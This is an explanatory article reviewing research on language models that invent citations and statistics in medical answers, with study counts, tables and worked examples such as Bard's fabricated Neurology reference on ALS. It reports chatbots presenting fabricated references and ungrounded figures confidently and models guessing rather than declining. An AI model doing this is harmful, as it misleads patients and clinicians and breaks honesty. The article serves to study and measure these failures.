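# Invented citations and statistics in language models' medical answers

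## What an invented citation or statistic is, and how a language model comes to write one

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. People ask them medical questions, including how common a disease is, what causes it, and which treatment works. The reply can look like a page from a medical review, with percentages and a list of references. Some of those references are to papers that don't exist, and some of the percentages don't come from any study. The false items are written in the same confident tone as the correct ones, so readers can't tell them apart by tone.

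In late 2023, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google Bard (later renamed Gemini) 21 questions about the frequency of four diseases, including amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves and muscles. They reported the results in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models* (2025). Bard cited an article titled "Prevalence of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Among Non-Hispanic Blacks in the United States, 1995 ...". It placed the article in the journal *Neurology*, 2020, volume 95, issue 16, pages e2080 to e2088, and gave a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. No such article exists. The journal, volume and issue are real, but the pages are not, and the DOI leads to an article unrelated to the question.

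### One token at a time

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, explain that developers train a language model on trillions of words, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token gets a position in a space of many dimensions. Words that tend to occur together end up close to each other, so "dog" lies near "puppy" and far from "dinosaur". During training, the model gets better at predicting how a sequence of words continues.

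Writing an answer is the same prediction in a loop. The model takes the question and the text it has produced so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reference is the product of all the steps:

P(reference) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

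Each factor measures how well a token fits the text before it, not whether the finished reference matches an entry in a library catalogue. Whether a paper exists affects these probabilities only through the training text. If thousands of articles cite a famous paper with the same title, journal and year, the correct continuation is also the most likely one, and the model writes a correct reference. A paper with only a handful of citations has much less influence on the probabilities.

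Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, compares the process to a phone's autocomplete and adds that once a wrong token is in the text, later tokens tend to stay consistent with it. Ansari offers this in a footnote and did not test it, but it fits how a model generates text, because every later probability depends on the text so far, including the wrong token. The autocomplete comparison slightly understates what the models can do, since they also reproduce many real references from training alone.

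### Writing one reference

Language models usually write references because someone asked for them. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave ten models the same topics with and without a request for references. His software found no formal citations in the 3,030 replies to prompts without a request, though it counted only fairly complete citations and could have missed a loose mention such as "a 2019 trial". Still, the request seems to be the main cause, because once a model has begun a reference list, the most likely next text is a reference.

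Zhu and colleagues recorded what Bard wrote but not the probabilities behind it, so the field-by-field account below is a reconstruction of how such a line can arise.

A reference normally begins with its authors' names. Bard's ALS reference gives none, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. When models do include names, the names are often believable. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, inspected invented references by hand and found surnames typical of a field recombined into author lists that belong to no paper.

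The title comes next, and its first five words also open a real title, *Prevalence of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, by Mehta, Kaye and colleagues (2018), a report from the US national ALS registry. A population group is a natural continuation because epidemiologists often split their figures by group. A country, a span of years and "A Population-Based Study" follow just as naturally. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern title drift, in which a title is close enough to real ones to seem familiar but matches none of them.

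*Neurology* is an obvious journal for an article on ALS, and 2020 suits a study whose data end in 2015. The journal and year leave very few plausible volume numbers, and 95 is a real volume. The page numbers also follow a pattern. An article by Sivakumar, Cochrane and colleagues in issue 14 of the same volume runs from e1971 to e1978, so a nine-page article starting at e2080 two issues later looks plausible.

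The reference ends with a DOI. *Neurology*'s DOIs begin with 10.1212/WNL, followed by a long string of digits, mostly zeros, and Bard's had that form. No DOI is correct for an article that does not exist, and one in the usual range can easily belong to a different article. Ansari calls this identifier hijacking. A reader who clicks the link arrives at a genuine paper and may stop checking there. Ansari recorded it as a secondary fault in 29 of 100 invented references from papers at a large AI conference. That figure comes from one person's coding of a list compiled by GPTZero, a company that sells detection software.

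So each field can be a good guess given the fields before it, even though the whole reference matches no real paper. For example, the titles, journals and years of three real papers, each from a different journal and year, can be combined in 27 ways, and only three of those combinations exist. Real references have more fields and far more possible values for each, so an even smaller share of the combinations exist.

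Zhao and colleagues have the clearest evidence that a reference can be well formed and still not exist. They gave four models 144 questions from six fields, including medicine, asked for a paragraph with references, and looked for each reference in two large scholarly databases. In one condition, the prompt restricted the references to a window of publication years. Only about one in a thousand references from OpenAI's GPT-4o fell outside the window, but the share that matched a real record dropped from 23.5% to 1.9%.

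Randomness in a model's output may add errors, but it isn't necessary for them. In the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues had switched it off, so that the program always took the most likely token, and the models still invented references. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) suggests that randomness likely accounts for a model's false details, but it can't account for the references invented in this experiment.

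A false reference can be copied from an earlier paper rather than newly invented. Ansari traced one to the first version of an earlier paper, which listed exactly the same non-existent work. Later versions of that paper removed it. He thinks a model probably learned the error from there, but this is a single case, and a human author could also have copied the reference by hand.

### A number in a sentence

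Statistics go wrong by the same route. Suppose a model has written that in the United States the prevalence of ALS (the share of people who have it at a given time) among Black people is, and now has to continue. For a common disease the next item would be a percentage. For one this rare it is a number of cases per 100,000, and the published literature holds several that fit:

- *Epidemiology of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a review, gives 2.3 for African Americans against 5.4 for European Americans, from the national registry. For whole populations it reports studies ranging from 4.1 to 8.4.
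- *Prevalence of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in the United States*, the registry's report for 2017, gives 2.8 for Black people. Its overall figure is 5.5, or 7.7 after an adjustment for cases that the registry missed, and its figures by age run from 0.6 to 19.5.
- *Racial Disparities in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of ALS Patients* cites 3.04 for Black people in one part of the Southeast, and an adjusted national estimate of 9.1 for everyone.

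Each of these numbers is specific to a particular year, place and method, none of which appear in the half-written sentence. A model could finish it with 2.3 or 2.8, or with 2.6, which lies between the two and reads just as well. If the 2.6 has no identifiable source, it is an ungrounded statistic.

Such a number is hard to catch because it may be close to the truth. Zhu and colleagues accepted any figure within 10% of their benchmark, and about three-quarters of ChatGPT-4's answers passed. Under that rule, 2.6 would pass against a benchmark of 2.8 and fail against one of 2.3, but neither result would show whether the number had come from a study.

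### Three failures

A language model may cite an article that does not exist, cite a real article that does not support the claim, or give a number that is wrong or has no source. Each of these failures needs its own check, and a system that does well on one may do badly on another.

When the source doesn't exist, the citation is a fabricated reference, like Bard's *Neurology* article. An inaccurate reference cites a real work but gets a detail wrong, such as the author, year, pages or identifier. For example, Bard cited the registry report by Mehta and colleagues with the year 2015, which is in the report's title, and pages 1210–1214, but the report appeared in 2018 on pages 1285–1289. A reader can still find that report. Zhu and colleagues classed nine of Bard's 65 different references as fabricated and seven as inaccurate.

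An unsupported citation refers to a work that exists, and its details may all be correct, but the work does not support the claim it is cited for. Resnik and Hosseini give the example of citing Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a book about how science changes, for a claim about ethical standards that Kuhn never made there. When Bard was asked how common hypertension was in the United States in 2019, it referred to a general Mayo Clinic page on high blood pressure. Readers can detect this kind of error only by reading the source.

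To check a number, someone has to find a study that reports it for the same population and period. Until then, a correct reference next to the number proves little.

One short answer can contain all three. A chatbot might give the prevalence of ALS among Black Americans as 2.6 per 100,000, with no study behind the figure, and add that Bard's *Neurology* article confirms it. It might then say that the rate doubled between 1995 and 2015, citing Mehta and colleagues, whose report covers only 2015. A reader who checks only the last reference will find a real government report and may well trust the rest.

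Researchers sort faulty references in roughly this way but use different names for the categories. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) treats all the kinds in the table below as levels of fabrication, while Resnik and Hosseini reserve "hallucinated" for works that do not exist.

| Fault | Resnik and Hosseini | Zhu and colleagues | *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* |
|---|---|---|---|
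| The work does not exist | Hallucinated | Fabricated | Level 1 |
| Real details mixed with false ones | Bibliometrically incorrect, if the work is real and the errors minor | Inaccurate, if the work is real | Level 2 |
| The work is real but does not support the claim | Contextually inaccurate | Irrelevant | Level 3 |

The number of invented references a study counts depends on which errors it labels as invented. One of Ansari's 100 "hallucinated" references cites a real paper but gives a wrong author list and the wrong conference. Zhu and colleagues would have called that reference inaccurate.

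Proving that a reference doesn't exist is also hard, because no database lists every publication. Zhao and colleagues therefore classed references that partly matched a record as "unresolved" rather than real or invented. They checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were invented and four were real. The other 15 stayed unresolved.

### With and without search

A memory-only answer, which researchers also call closed-book, draws on what the model learned in training. For a search-enabled answer, the system first retrieves documents from the web or a database and adds their text to the model's input. This makes a correct citation considerably more likely, because the model predicts each token from text that now includes the correct title and year, and it is likely to copy them.

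A model connected to a database still writes its answer through the same loop. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that such a model may invent or corrupt bibliographic details while it processes the search results. The model can also cite a retrieved document for a claim that the document does not support.

A reader cannot tell from a product's name whether an answer was written from memory alone or after a search. According to Zhu and colleagues, Bard could draw on live information online in 2023, while ChatGPT relied on its training data. Yet Bard produced the fabricated references, and all 20 distinct references from ChatGPT-4 were real. The ALS reference is a good example of an invented citation but a poor example of writing from memory alone, because the text does not show whether Bard searched first.

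### The word "hallucination"

Invented citations and statistics are usually called hallucinations, a term that Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes as plausible but nonfactual content. Smith and colleagues object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", which means producing a false memory without intending to deceive. *Black Box Warning* also recommends "confabulation", because clinicians will recognise it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Its example is a model that, given the same question about the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names the right target and sometimes a wrong one. An error that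 a model repeats every time because its training data contain it would not count as a confabulation under this definition.

"Fabrication" avoids any claim about minds or senses, but it has a legal meaning in research. US rules define it as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Resnik and Hosseini therefore apply the term to a researcher who publishes invented references without checking them, when those references serve as data, as in a review article. Definitions of "hallucination" also vary among the 21 sources reviewed in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, which is partly why the review did not pool their results.

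## 2023: the first counts of invented references in ChatGPT's medical answers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and medical editors soon noticed problems with its references. An editorial in *JMIR Medical Education*, *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, included an interview in which the chatbot cited a paper on mobile apps for medical education, supposedly from the same journal. The journal had never published it, and the two DOIs ChatGPT supplied led to real articles on other subjects.

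One example can't show how often ChatGPT invents references, so several groups of researchers began counting them. The models they tested, mostly GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4, are long obsolete, but most later tests still check references in much the same way.

### The counts from early 2023

One of the earliest counts came from a February 2023 study in which three researchers asked GPT-3.5 20 medical questions based on the aims of recent articles in leading journals, then followed each answer with "Do you have references for this?" They had planned to rate how relevant the references were, but they couldn't find the first six, so they checked whether each reference existed instead. Walters and Wilder (2023), who later collected the early counts in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, list 69% of the 59 references as fabricated. Nearly all the references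 named either authors with earlier work on the subject or a recognised organisation, which made the fakes look credible. Experts also graded 17 of the answers and found major factual errors in five, including a death toll about ten times too high for *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery.

*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) checked the references in 30 short papers that GPT-3.5 wrote for a general audience on 12 April 2023. The papers covered every pairing of ten medical fields with three themes: prevention, recent advances and healthcare disparities. The prompts required at least three references per paper from Medline, a large database of medical journals, each with its PMID (PubMed record number). Two researchers searched for every reference in Medline, Google Scholar and a directory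 of open-access journals. Of the 115 references, 54 (47%) did not exist, 53 (46%) were real but had at least one wrong detail, and eight (7%) were correct.

The 7% figure is low in large part because of the PMIDs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked each reference's authors, title, journal, year, volume, pages and PMID. The PMID was wrong in 93% of references, the same share that had any error at all, so GPT-3.5 seems to have got the PMID right only when everything else was right too. That isn't very surprising, because it is almost impossible to work out a paper's PMID from its title and authors. Volume and page numbers were each wrong in 64% of references, and the year in 60%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that accuracy might have been better if they hadn't asked for PMIDs. The PMIDs don't affect the 47% figure, because the researchers judged separately whether each work existed.

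The share of fabricated references also varied by theme. It was 66% in papers on healthcare disparities, 36% in those on prevention and 34% in those on recent advances. Across individual fields, it ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology, but each field had only 9 to 14 references, too few to rank the fields.

Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023) found a much lower figure in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*. They asked ChatGPT for 50 research topics suitable for medical undergraduates in India, then had it write a research protocol on each, with references and DOIs. Five researchers searched separately for all 178 references and found no trace of 28, or about 16%. For 69 references, the DOI did not exist or belonged to another article, but in 41 of those cases the article itself was real. The test was lenient because a reference counted as genuine if any part of the article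 or its abstract appeared online.

Wagner and Ertl-Wagner (2023) collected a larger sample in radiology for *Accuracy of Information and References Using ChatGPT-3*. They asked ChatGPT 88 questions from radiologists' daily work and could not find 219 (64%) of the 343 references it gave. Of the 124 real references, only 47 (14% of all those cited) contained enough information to answer the question, so checking only whether references existed would not have caught the other 77.

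Other counts varied just as widely. *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* found that ChatGPT fabricated 31% of 610 references on kidney disease and that another 7% were too incomplete to classify. *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* found that GPT-3.5 invented 159 of the 162 articles it cited, or 98%.

*The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, a study of drugs for preventing migraine, reports that 66% of 115 citations were invented. The researchers included some drugs with no role in treating migraine, as negative controls. ChatGPT produced believable studies for those too, sometimes with summaries of their findings. A patient who asked about such a drug could have concluded that there was evidence for it.

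### Pooling the counts, and comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4

Walters and Wilder pooled six of the early studies and found that 51% of the 732 citations were fabricated. This figure mostly reflects which studies were large, so it is not a good estimate of ChatGPT's overall rate of invention. The radiology questions supplied 343 of the citations, and without them the pooled rate falls to about 39%. The six studies also included one on geography, where 17 of 18 citations (94%) were fabricated.

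Walters and Wilder's own experiment is more informative because it gave two models the same task. In the first week of April 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write papers on 42 topics, each with at least five scholarly sources. The topics extended beyond medicine and included the health effects of e-cigarettes, the purpose of Stonehenge and the origins of the idea of purgatory. They counted a cited work as real if they found a match or near-match for both its title and its authors, and treated a wrong journal or year as an error in a real citation.

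By that rule, 55% of GPT-3.5's 222 citations were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's 414. Among the real ones, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 had a substantive error, most often in a number. GPT-4 also cited nearly twice as many works per paper, so the average number of fabricated references per paper fell less sharply than the percentage did, from 2.9 with GPT-3.5 to 1.8 with GPT-4.

GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the journal articles it cited but only 23% of the books. Medical papers cite mostly articles, so 73% is probably the better figure to compare with the medical counts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each invented 70% of the book chapters they cited, although the samples were small (ten chapters from GPT-3.5 and 23 from GPT-4).

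Walters and Wilder doubted that word prediction alone could explain these results, because one might then expect every citation to be fabricated or otherwise wrong. They suggested that perhaps ChatGPT tries to recognise citations and copy them exactly. This doesn't follow, because word prediction alone also gets citations of widely cited works right.

### Rebuilding systematic reviews

Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) set a harder task in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question that meet stated criteria. The researchers took 11 systematic reviews from 2020 on disorders of the rotator cuff (the muscles and tendons around the shoulder joint). In July 2023, they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard the same criteria and asked them to name the randomised trials that qualified. They compared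 the answers with the reviews' own lists, which had 109 references in all.

A reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The rates were 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard. In one answer, four of Bard's five titles began with the same words about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, and Bard attributed all four to the journal *Arthroscopy*.

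Most of the real references were the wrong ones. GPT-4 found 15 of the 109 trials, GPT-3.5 found 13 and Bard found none. Fewer than half of GPT-4's 85 real references were randomised studies, although the prompt had asked only for those. GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate of the three, but it would still have been nearly useless for finding the trials.

### A score for faulty references

In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024) tried to grade the faults in references, because a single percentage counts every faulty reference equally. They surveyed librarians and doctors about which details matter most and settled on seven items. An error in the title, authors, journal or DOI adds two points, and an error in the date, web link or relevance adds one. Scores range from 0 for a perfect reference to 11 for the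 worst.

They gave six chatbots ten prompts on subjects such as asthma in older adults and septic shock in infants, and asked for ten references each time. Bard replied that it could not help and produced none. The table shows how many references from the other five had an error in each item. The last row gives each chatbot's median score.

| Item | Points | ChatGPT 3.5 (100 references) | Bing (70) | Perplexity (95) | Elicit (100) | SciSpace (100) |
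|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title misspelled, incomplete or non-existent | 2 | 82 | 46 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| An author missing, misspelled or non-existent | 2 | 89 | 65 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Journal missing, misspelled, non-existent, or not the one that published the paper | 2 | 83 | 49 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| DOI missing, wrong, or for another paper | 2 | 89 | 53 | 73 | 4 | 8 |
| Publication date missing or wrong | 1 | 88 | 61 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
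| Web link missing, broken, or to another paper | 1 | 84 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 3 |
| Keywords of the prompt absent from title, abstract and keywords | 1 | 77 | 50 | 63 | 58 | 60 |
| Median score | 11 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Elicit and SciSpace, which are built for finding research papers, made no errors in titles, authors or journals. But more than half of their references failed the relevance test, a rate about as bad as that of Perplexity, a general search chatbot. Relevance is worth only one point in 11, so these failures barely lowered their scores.

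The score separates the extremes well. By its rules, the *Neurology* article on ALS that Bard invented for Zhu and colleagues would get 10, one point below the maximum only because its title was on topic. The middle of the scale is harder to interpret, because a missing detail counts as much as a false one. A real, relevant paper listed without its DOI, link or date scores 4, and so does one with a misspelled title and a misspelled author. A reader therefore can't tell from a score of 4 whether the work exists.

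Later researchers have simplified it. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* adds one point for each of five possible errors and drops the weights and the relevance item.

### Why the rates ran from 16% to 91%

The studies below all counted invented references, but they differ in nearly everything else. *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* reports 98%, which is outside even this range.

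| Study | Model | Task | What counted as invented | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athaluri and colleagues | ChatGPT | Protocols on 50 topics of its own choosing | No trace online | 16% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 42 general papers | No near-match for title and authors | 18% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-4 | Trials for 11 reviews | Two of three details wrong | 28.6% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Same | Same | 39.6% |
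| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 30 short medical papers | Work does not exist | 47% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 42 general papers | No near-match for title and authors | 55% |
| Wagner and Ertl-Wagner | ChatGPT | 88 radiology questions | Not found online | 64% |
| The 20-question test | GPT-3.5 | Questions based on recent articles | Work does not exist | 69% |
| Chelli and colleagues | Bard | Trials for 11 reviews | Two of three details wrong | 91.4% |

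The definition of an invented reference can by itself change the reported rate a lot. If Athaluri and colleagues had counted every reference with a bad DOI as invented, their rate would have risen from 16% to 39%. If Bhattacharyya and colleagues had counted every reference with any error, theirs would have risen from 47% to 93%. The two-out-of-three rule of Chelli and colleagues falls between these definitions. It counts a real paper with the wrong first author and the wrong year as a hallucination, although a reader could find the paper in seconds by its title. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*, a more recent comparison of chatbots, uses nearly the same rule, so the problem affects newer figures too.

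But definitions explain little, if any, of the gap between 16% and 47%, because Athaluri and Bhattacharyya both counted a real article with wrong details as real. The topics are a more likely reason. Athaluri used broad topics that ChatGPT had suggested, such as exercise and cognitive function, and a model probably suggests topics that are common in its training text. Narrower topics also tended to have more fake articles in *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles*. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found the same effect in a later model, GPT-4o, which fabricated 6% of references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.

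Asking for more references may also raise the rate of invented ones, since a model that has used up the well-known papers still has to fill the list. Bard's near-identical titles on tranexamic acid look like an example. The evidence is thin, though. Chelli and colleagues tried each prompt with and without a minimum number of papers, but kept whichever version gave the longer list and did not report separate hallucination rates. In Walters and Wilder's experiment, GPT-4 gave the longer lists but had the lower rate, so list length can't be the only factor.

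The effect of the model is the easiest to isolate, because three studies each gave the same task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 invented a smaller share of its references each time, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The share fell from 55% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4 in Walters and Wilder's study, from 98% to 21% in *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles*, and from 40% to 29% on the rotator cuff reviews. The rate on one task was therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

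### Human authors also cite badly

Wrong references are an old problem in medicine. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier studies that found between 4% and 48% of references in peer-reviewed journals were inaccurate. One fair objection to the early counts is that they held ChatGPT to a standard that published authors don't meet.

The objection is partly right about inaccurate references. In Walters and Wilder's test, 43% of GPT-3.5's real citations and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, and both figures fall within the human range. Bhattacharyya's 93% is far above that range, but it includes references to nonexistent works and to real papers whose only error may have been the PMID. The comparison is also unequal because the human authors could look up their sources and had editors to correct them, while ChatGPT wrote from memory, and few doctors could write a reference list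 with PMIDs that way.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues reply that the errors differ in kind, and that fabricating 47% of references is more serious than any number of slips. This seems right, because a reader can still find and check a paper cited with the wrong page number, but may spend a long time searching for a fabricated one before concluding that it doesn't exist. The 4% to 48% range measures slips, so it isn't a human fabrication rate that can be compared with the 47%.

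## Prevalence figures and other numbers: tests of accuracy since 2023

In the early counts, checkers could sort references into real and invented by searching for their titles. A statistic has no title, so if a checker finds no study that reports it, the figure may be invented, or the checker may have missed the study.

Even a corrected figure can be untraceable. In *BioMedLM*, Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) describe a small language model that they trained only on medical research articles and abstracts, and then on question-and-answer pairs from public web pages. When they asked it what vitamin D does, it ended its answer by claiming that about 1 in 10 people in the United States are deficient. They report that the model still hallucinated, "especially around numerical values", and put the true figure at 35%, but they credit this to "basic fact-checking" and name no study. The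 share also depends on the blood level that counts as deficient, which neither the model nor the researchers specify.

### How a medical number goes wrong

Some wrong numbers are ungrounded statistics, with no source at all. Others start from a real figure and misuse it.

A figure in a model's answer may be out of date. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argue that a model trained before official guidance changed will give the old guidance as confidently as it gives settled knowledge. They don't measure how often this happens, but it could affect many people. In a survey they cite, about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information as of March 2026.

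A model can also give a real figure that belongs to another disease or population. For example, the US registry's overall prevalence of ALS for 2017 is almost twice the figure for Black Americans. If an answer about Black Americans used the overall prevalence, a reader who searched for the number would still find it in a genuine government report.

Incidence and prevalence are easy to confuse. Incidence counts new cases over a period, usually a year, while prevalence counts all existing cases. If the rates are steady, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the average duration of the disease. For example, a disease that 2 in 100,000 people develop each year, and that lasts three years on average, has a prevalence of about 6 per 100,000. Giving the incidence as the prevalence would understate it by a factor of three. For a lifelong disease such as diabetes, the error is much larger.

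A model can also drop the denominator. If it changes "2.8 per 100,000" to "2.8%", the figure is 1,000 times too high. Similarly, a claim that something doubles the risk leaves out the starting risk, so it could describe a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000 or from 10% to 20%.

When researchers compare an answer with a benchmark, they simply count all these errors as wrong. None of the studies below sorted wrong answers by cause, so their results don't show how many figures were invented and how many were real figures in the wrong place.

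### Right without a source

A guessed figure can be close to a published one, as in the ALS example, but an invented title will almost never match a real paper's.

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) is one of the few studies to measure claims that are correct but ungrounded. The researchers had models analyse databases, including one of hospital records, and checked a sample of 1,850 findings for correct facts that could not be derived from the data and instructions supplied. On the hospital records, such facts appeared in 9.1% of findings from MiniMax-M2, 6.2% from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 2.9% from GPT-5.2 and none from five of the ten models. The ranking of the models means little because the samples averaged only about 60 findings per model and database. The facts were not all numbers, and the rates leave out ungrounded facts that were false.

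The benchmark may be open to dispute. The ALS registry's adjusted and unadjusted figures for 2017 differ so much that a model giving one would fail a test that used the other, even though both have a good source. Stroke has the same problem on a larger scale. The Global Burden of Disease project uses a statistical model to estimate disease rates worldwide. In *The concordance and correlation of Global Burden of Disease stroke incidence rates*, Youkee and Wolfe found that its figures agreed only to a limited extent with registers that count strokes in defined populations. The estimates were less accurate outside high-income countries.

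### What a wrong prevalence does to a test result

Here is an illustration with made-up figures. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it is positive in 90% of people who have the disease, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it is negative in 95% of people who don't. The chance that a positive result is true also depends on the prevalence:

P(disease | positive) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

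If the prevalence is 1%, 100 of every 10,000 people have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 people without it, 495 also test positive. So 90 of the 585 positive results are true, or about 15%.

Suppose a chatbot instead gives the prevalence as 5%. The same calculation then produces 450 true positives out of 925 positive results, or about 49%. A patient who relied on that figure would think a positive result was about as likely to be right as wrong, when the odds are more than five to one against the disease.

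Small errors matter much less. Stating a prevalence of 1.1% instead of 1% changes the chance that a positive result is correct from about 15% to 17%. A tolerance of 10% of the true value is therefore reasonable here, but an accuracy test that accepts any answer "under 5%" would miss errors that change the meaning of a result.

### Zhu and colleagues' 21 questions

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether chatbots could supply background rates for drug safety research. Researchers compare how often a medical problem occurs among people taking a drug with how often it would occur anyway, which is the background rate. A background rate that is too high can hide a real danger, and one that is too low can suggest a danger that doesn't exist.

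Eleven of the team's questions covered hypertension and diabetes, and ten covered ALS and laryngeal cancer, which are rare. They asked for incidence or prevalence in the United States, for different periods and for groups such as one sex or age band. One researcher collected benchmark figures from government statistics and published studies, and a second checked them. The team asked each chatbot every question twice, on different dates between 31 October and 17 November 2023, and opened a new chat each time. They accepted answers within 10% of the benchmark.

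| | ChatGPT-4 | Bard | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, out of 42 | 32 (76.2%) | 21 (50.0%) | 19 (45.2%) |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| No answer | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Accuracy on common diseases | 81.8% | 63.6% | 72.7% |
| Accuracy on rare diseases | 70.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Same answer on both dates, within 10% | 71.4% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

ChatGPT-4 was the most accurate, but it gave more wrong figures than ChatGPT-3.5, because ChatGPT-3.5 left 16 questions unanswered. Counting only the questions each model answered, ChatGPT-3.5 was right 73% of the time and ChatGPT-4 78%, a much smaller gap than when all questions are counted.

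All three models did worse on rare diseases, as expected if models learn rarely stated facts badly, but only ChatGPT-3.5's drop was statistically significant. It was right on 3 of 20 attempts. Since it gave only seven wrong answers in the whole test, at least ten of its 17 failures on rare diseases must have been unanswered questions. That is better for a user than ten false figures, but a single accuracy percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

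The consistency figures exclude questions that a chatbot failed to answer on both dates. Even so, ChatGPT-4 gave matching answers to only about seven questions in ten. A user who asked once could not know whether the figure would change the next day. Asking twice is an easy check, but a model can repeat the same wrong figure.

At least 11 of Bard's 21 accurate answers came without a reference that supported them, because only ten of its 109 references contained enough information to answer the question correctly. ChatGPT-4 did better, with 27 of its 52 references containing the necessary information.

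In an exploratory test, Zhu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 documents containing the benchmark figures, and its accuracy on questions about disease frequency rose to 89.5%. This suggests that much of the original inaccuracy came from failures to recall the figures, but about one answer in ten was still inaccurate when the supplied text contained the right number. Someone also had to find the right documents first, which is most of the work of a literature search.

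The study probably overstates the chatbots' accuracy a little. Zhu and colleagues chose rare diseases for which reliable figures existed, and they asked only about years before 2021 because ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. This made out-of-date answers unlikely. The study also covered only four diseases, one country and one language. All its authors worked for the drug company Sanofi at the time or held a fellowship from it, though the company had no obvious interest in any of the three chatbots.

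### EBMQA: 22,000 questions and the cost of guessing

Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger test in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical vs. Semantic Medical Knowledge*. They built a set of 105,222 multiple-choice questions, called EBMQA, from the database behind a diagnostic tool made by the company Kahun. The database draws on more than 50,000 peer-reviewed publications. They tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 24,542 of the questions.

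A test based on EBMQA, a set of medical questions, included 22,000 numeric questions. For each one, the model had to choose the range that contained the right figure or answer "I do not know". One question asked how strongly factor V deficiency, a shortage of a clotting protein, is associated with clots in the veins of the brain. The options were under 5% of cases, between 5% and 42%, and over 42%. Most questions in the full set ask how often people with a disease have a particular symptom or finding, and fewer than 900 ask for a prevalence.

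In *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (2025), Claude 3 answered 63.7% of the numeric questions and was right on 61.3% of those. GPT-4 answered 96.4% and was right on 56.7%. The abstract of the 2024 version mistakenly gives Claude 3's accuracy as 63.7%, its answer rate. The journal version corrects this to 61.3%.

Because the two models answered such different numbers of questions, it is more useful to count every outcome as a share of all 22,000:

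| Outcome | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8,583 (39.0%) | 12,038 (54.7%) |
| Wrong | 5,422 (24.6%) | 9,177 (41.7%) |
| "I do not know" | 7,995 (36.3%) | 785 (3.6%) |

GPT-4 gave 3,455 more right answers than Claude 3, but also 3,755 more wrong ones. On an exam that gives a point for each right answer and has no penalty for wrong ones, GPT-4 would score much higher, but such scoring rewards guessing. If the exam also deducted a point for each wrong answer, Claude 3 would finish slightly ahead. For a doctor or patient, a false figure is usually worse than no figure, so Claude 3's results seem preferable, even though it left more than a third of the questions unanswered.

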